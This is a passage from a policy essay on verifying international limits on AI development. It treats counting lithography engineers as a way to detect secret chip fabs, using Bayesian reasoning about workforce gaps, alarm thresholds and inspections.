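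A list of everyone who had worked on EUV at ASML would have been more useful, but ASML often couldn't say where those people are now, because European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. Some of those who can't be found may simply have retired. Reuters was told that some recruits with foreign citizenship had received Chinese passports while keeping their old ones, so even border records might list one person as two. An agreement could create an exception to the privacy rules for a short list of specialists, and inspectors could take fingerprints at the sites they visit, though that wouldn't help at a laboratory they didn't know about.

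The project came to light because some people who knew about it spoke to journalists. The false names worked on outsiders, but former colleagues recognised one another straight away. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends secure and anonymous channels for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward under their agreement, because states would sign it only if many people were already worried about AI. Engineers on a patriotic project to make their country independent might feel less troubled by their work. But the Shenzhen sources talked even though they had no agreement to point to and no official channel to use.

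Later reports give no sign that the prototype has moved into production. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while commercial EUV machines use sources of 250 watts or more. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious.

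China has made more progress with the older type of lithography machine that SMIC uses for its 7 nm chips. In July 2026 Reuters identified the maker as Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has no website. Reuters' source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from two better-known lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Company and recruitment records show Aishengna shares an address with Yuliangsheng, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. If machine makers as well as fabs had to report to the register, inspectors would have seen dozens of lithography specialists change employer at about the same time, and could have asked what the new company made.

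## What an unexplained gap proves, and what to do about it

Dozens of lithography specialists might change employers at once because a state is starting a secret project or because two companies have merged. A gap in the workforce balance is just as ambiguous, since honest states produce gaps too. A verifier's level of concern should depend on how likely a secret fab seemed beforehand, and on how much more often such gaps appear in states with a secret fab than in states without one.

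### From a gap to a probability

Suppose the verifier thinks, before counting, that there is a 5 percent chance of a secret fab. It then finds a gap that would appear in 60 percent of states with a secret fab and 20 percent of states without one. Out of 1,000 states like this one, 50 would have a secret fab, and 30 of those would show the gap. Of the 950 states without a secret fab, 190 would also show it. Only 30 of the 220 states with the gap, or about 14 percent, would have a secret fab.

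The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in odds:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is with a secret fab than without one, which is 60 / 20 = 3. The odds of a secret fab were 5 to 95, or 1/19, before the evidence, so they are 3/19 after it, and the probability is 3 / (3 + 19), or 13.6 percent. The state is therefore probably not cheating, though the same evidence would make cheating probable if a secret fab had already seemed about as likely as not.

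The ratio of three is invented, but the worked balance for China gives better ones. With a register of all experienced engineers and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the smaller hidden fab sets off the alarm 55 percent of the time. The ratio is therefore 11, and an alarm raises the probability of a secret fab from 5 to 37 percent. With public sources alone, the same fab raises the chance of an alarm only from 5 to 5.2 percent. An alarm would then leave the probability of a secret fab at about 5 percent, even though it would mean a gap of about 20,000 engineers.

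The size of the gap matters as well. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood ratio for a gap of g people is

e^((gh − h²/2) / σ²)

where h is the hidden workforce and g leaves out the people whom inspectors would fail to find in an honest state. For h = 250 and the register's σ of 142, a gap of 250 has a ratio of about 5, and a gap of 400 has a ratio of about 30. A gap of 125 has a ratio of exactly 1, because it is halfway between what the verifier would expect with the fab and without it. The formula shouldn't be trusted for very large gaps. A gap of 5,000 would staff 20 of the smaller fabs, and it is much likelier that a large company sent in the wrong file.

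The 5 percent is a judgment, and officials will disagree about it. After a gap with a likelihood ratio of three, an official who started at 30 percent should move to 56 percent, and one who started at 1 percent should move to 3 percent. They can therefore want to respond differently even if they agree about the evidence.

### Adding a second sign

Baker lists other ways to look for a secret fab. A state can use "national technical means", its own satellites and other intelligence systems, to watch for construction. It can also monitor fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or chipmaking machines.

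Suppose the verifier has found the engineer gap and then discovers an order for etching gases that no declared fab placed. If such an order is also three times as likely with a secret fab as without one, the odds of a secret fab become 9/19 and the probability 32 percent. A third sign of the same strength would raise it to 59 percent. If the verifier instead looks for such an order and finds none, the probability falls. For example, if the order would turn up in 60 percent of cases with a secret fab and 20 percent without, its absence is half as likely with a secret fab as without one (40/80), and the probability drops from 14 percent, its level after the gap alone, to 7 percent.

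Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that an innocent cause of one doesn't make the other more likely. Suppose the second sign is a drop in the insured headcount of the company whose engineers are missing. One badly filled-in report could cause both. If the drop would follow the gap 80 percent of the time when there is a secret fab and 60 percent of the time when there isn't, its ratio is only 1.33, and it raises the probability from 14 to 17 percent. If the headcount comes from the same file that produced the gap, the drop doesn't change the probability.

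American intelligence made this mistake before the Iraq war of 2003. It had almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made them up. A presidential commission later found that nearly all the evidence for the laboratories came from him. A verifier should therefore trace each sign back to the person or record it came from before counting it as new evidence.

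### What to do when a gap appears

Suppose inspectors can't find 760 of the 46,200 people on the Chinese register. That is 300 more than the 460 they would expect in an honest state. They should first send the state a list of the names and ask for an explanation within perhaps 30 days. They could add to the list a few people whose whereabouts they already know, to see whether the state answers truthfully.

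The state might reply that 180 of the missing engineers have joined a new machine maker that hasn't reported yet. Meanwhile, the verifier should recheck its own records for misspelled names, deaths, and people who changed jobs between two reporting dates. If this removes another 60 names, 520 remain, which is close to the expected number. But the state's explanation for the 180 is still unverified, so inspectors should visit the machine maker and ask to meet a random sample of them.

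If many of those people aren't there, the next step is to request access to a site. This is hard because the balance gives the number of missing engineers but not their location. Their names may help, since former colleagues may know which city they moved to, and the verifier can look there for unusual construction or deliveries. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes challenge inspections for hidden AI training, along with visits to sites picked at random. Challenge inspections would also suit a suspected fab. Baker also suggests searching declared fabs for undeclared machines and comparing the building with its design to find secret rooms, which could reveal a hidden production line beside a legal one.

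A site visit needs less surprise than a headcount, because engineers can drive back to their declared factory in an afternoon, while a lithography machine weighs tens of tonnes and takes weeks to install. The bigger obstacle to site visits is likely to be political. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no member is known to have requested one. Random visits would help because they don't require anyone to make an accusation.

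The table shows how the probability might change as the verifier takes these steps. The percentages are invented, and each pair is conditional on the findings above it.

| Finding | Chance with a secret fab | Chance without | Probability of a secret fab afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The count shows a gap | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| The state gives a plausible explanation | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Rechecking the records leaves most of the gap | 80% | 40% | 17% |
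| Several of the people sampled can't be found | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| The suspected site turns out to be a warehouse | 50% | 100% | 34% |

The warehouse doesn't clear the state, because the fab could be somewhere else. An agreement should therefore specify what happens if the verifier has taken every step and still isn't sure. For example, it might allow more visits for a year.

### Where to set the alarm

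A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fabs. These figures are for the register of all experienced engineers and the smaller hidden fab, assuming a 5 percent probability, before the count, that such a fab exists.

| False-alarm rate | Gap that triggers an alarm (people above the expected number) | Chance of an alarm with the fab | Probability of a fab after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
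|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 82% | 18% | 1% |
| 5% | 234 | 55% | 37% | 2% |
| 1% | 330 | 29% | 60% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 439 | 9% | 83% | 5% |

With the strictest threshold, an alarm would be convincing, but the verifier would miss ten of these fabs for each one it caught. More than four in five alarms would be false with the loosest threshold.

No single threshold suits every response, because a letter costs much less than a demand to enter a military base. Let F be the harm of taking a step against an honest state and M the harm of leaving a secret fab alone. If the step would certainly expose the fab, it is worth taking when the probability exceeds

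F / (F + M)

If an unnecessary letter does 1 percent as much harm as missing a secret fab, the verifier should send one whenever the probability of a secret fab is above about 1 percent. If an unjustified demand to enter a military site does half as much harm as missing a fab, the verifier should make that demand only when the probability is above 33 percent. If wrongly abandoning the agreement does twice as much harm as missing a fab, the verifier should abandon it only when the probability is above 67 percent. On these figures, a 14 percent chance of a secret fab justifies questions and record checks but not a demand to enter a military site.

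False alarms use up inspectors' time and the other side's patience. They are more dangerous if a government can respond with force. The Plan A scenario, for instance, puts each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a false alarm could then lead to rapid destruction. Governments should never respond within minutes to an engineer count, because checking one takes weeks.

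Repeated false alarms can also teach a verifier to ignore real ones. In the spring of 1973, Israel spent heavily preparing for an Egyptian attack that didn't come. That October, its intelligence service mistook similar Egyptian preparations for an exercise until hours before Egypt attacked. A state planning a secret fab could exploit this by letting groups of engineers drop off the register for harmless reasons several years in a row.

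At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a yearly count has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. If the verifier ran ten separate counts a year, one for each specialty and region, it would average one false alarm every two years. Analysts can reasonably trust an alarm less after several false ones, but the verifier should also find out what caused them and correct the count. It could keep its analysts alert by secretly deleting 250 names from a test copy of the records and checking whether the analysts notice.

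### Why a small gap proves little

If the register produces no alarm, the probability of the smaller fab falls from 5 to about 2 percent. This drop is useful, but it depends on the hidden engineers being on the register. If there is an even chance that a cheating state would use people who were never on it, the probability falls only to about 4 percent. If the check uses public sources alone, the absence of an alarm hardly changes the probability.

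*Verification for International AI Governance* lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the challenges of AI verification. The asymmetry is severe for secret fabs, because one photograph of a working production line could prove that a fab exists, while a state trying to prove it had none would have to account for every building and every engineer. So if a government says its engineers are all accounted for, that gives some reassurance, provided the register is good, but it doesn't show that the government is complying.

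### Would a secret fab come to light anyway?

Some researchers think other methods would probably find a secret fab without a count of engineers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI paper that suggests whistleblower programmes may be enough, also rates intelligence gathering on unregistered chip plants as highly feasible within a year. It argues that tracking critical components such as EUV machines would probably make it possible to prevent covert chip production for years.

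That argument is weaker for a single fab that uses older lithography machines and takes its memory from a stockpile. The case for whistleblowers depends on how likely staff are to report the fab. If each of the smaller fab's 800 staff had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 55 percent in the first year and 91 percent within three. At 1 in 10,000, the chances would be 8 percent and 21 percent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for a patriotic project with armed guards.

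Counting engineers would make whistleblowers more useful, though it wouldn't overturn MIRI's conclusion. If an anonymous message named ten engineers at a secret site, inspectors could check within days whether they were registered somewhere else. *Mechanisms* proposes tracking specialists, and estimates that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip fabrication. That estimate fits a short list of people with advanced experience better than a count of every fab engineer.

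In MIRI's later draft agreement, Scher and colleagues are less keen on tracking engineers. They say states could extend monitoring to engineers at extra cost, but that monitoring chip companies might be cheaper, since the industry's complex dependencies would stop small groups of rogue individuals from building their own fabs. This argument is persuasive for rogue individuals, but a state can order companies to help it build a fab. Monitoring companies would show that 250 engineers had left SMIC, but the verifier would still need something like a register to find out where they went.

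*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that fabs able to make frontier AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, and expects this to hold for some years. As AI needs less computing power to become dangerous, smaller and simpler fabs would start to matter. The survey argues that hidden data centres would become impossible to find before hidden fabs did, because the fabs would still be larger. Counting engineers could help find hidden fabs as they shrink, because a fab with a tenth of the smaller fab's output would still need about 240 experienced engineers, whereas a data centre with a tenth as many chips uses roughly a tenth of the power. Yet only two of the eight proposals the survey compares, both from MIRI, include monitoring where researchers work, while five include protections for whistleblowers.

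*The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, also describes new chips as much easier to track than chips already sold. It warns that this would change if someone found a way to make AI chips without huge fabs, which it describes as unlikely in the near term. It adds that lost control over new production would be difficult to regain. An engineer count would offer little protection against such a method, since it might need different skills, and people with those skills wouldn't be on the register.

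The AI Futures Project is less certain about hidden projects in general. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after its scenario, it says that many on its team had different intuitions about them and that substantial uncertainty remains. Readers' comments on that post discuss the group's median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. Counting fab engineers would not find chips that a state had already hidden, but it could reduce uncertainty about whether the state was replacing them as they wore out. The group also wants faster work on lie detectors. If those became reliable, inspectors could learn more by questioning a few dozen senior engineers than by counting tens of thousands.

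*Verification for International AI Governance* puts most weight on checks at data centres, and none of its three main findings concerns secret chip factories. It does say that states can use their own intelligence to learn in broad terms what another country is investing in computing and power, and that verifiers often need to combine tools because every tool is imperfect. Counting engineers would fit that advice without changing the paper's conclusions. A state could make a rough count from public records without permission, but an accurate count needs the other country's cooperation.

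Friedman objects that monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken an agreement, but can't give it a reason to stay in one as the balance of power changes. He also points out that the parties would still have to trust the initial declarations, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. A better count of engineers wouldn't resolve these objections, and a register might make the politics harder, because each side would suspect the other of using it to recruit spies. He would rather begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can reverse. Following that approach, the two governments could start by letting inspectors compare staff lists with the people present at two or three ordinary fabs in each country.
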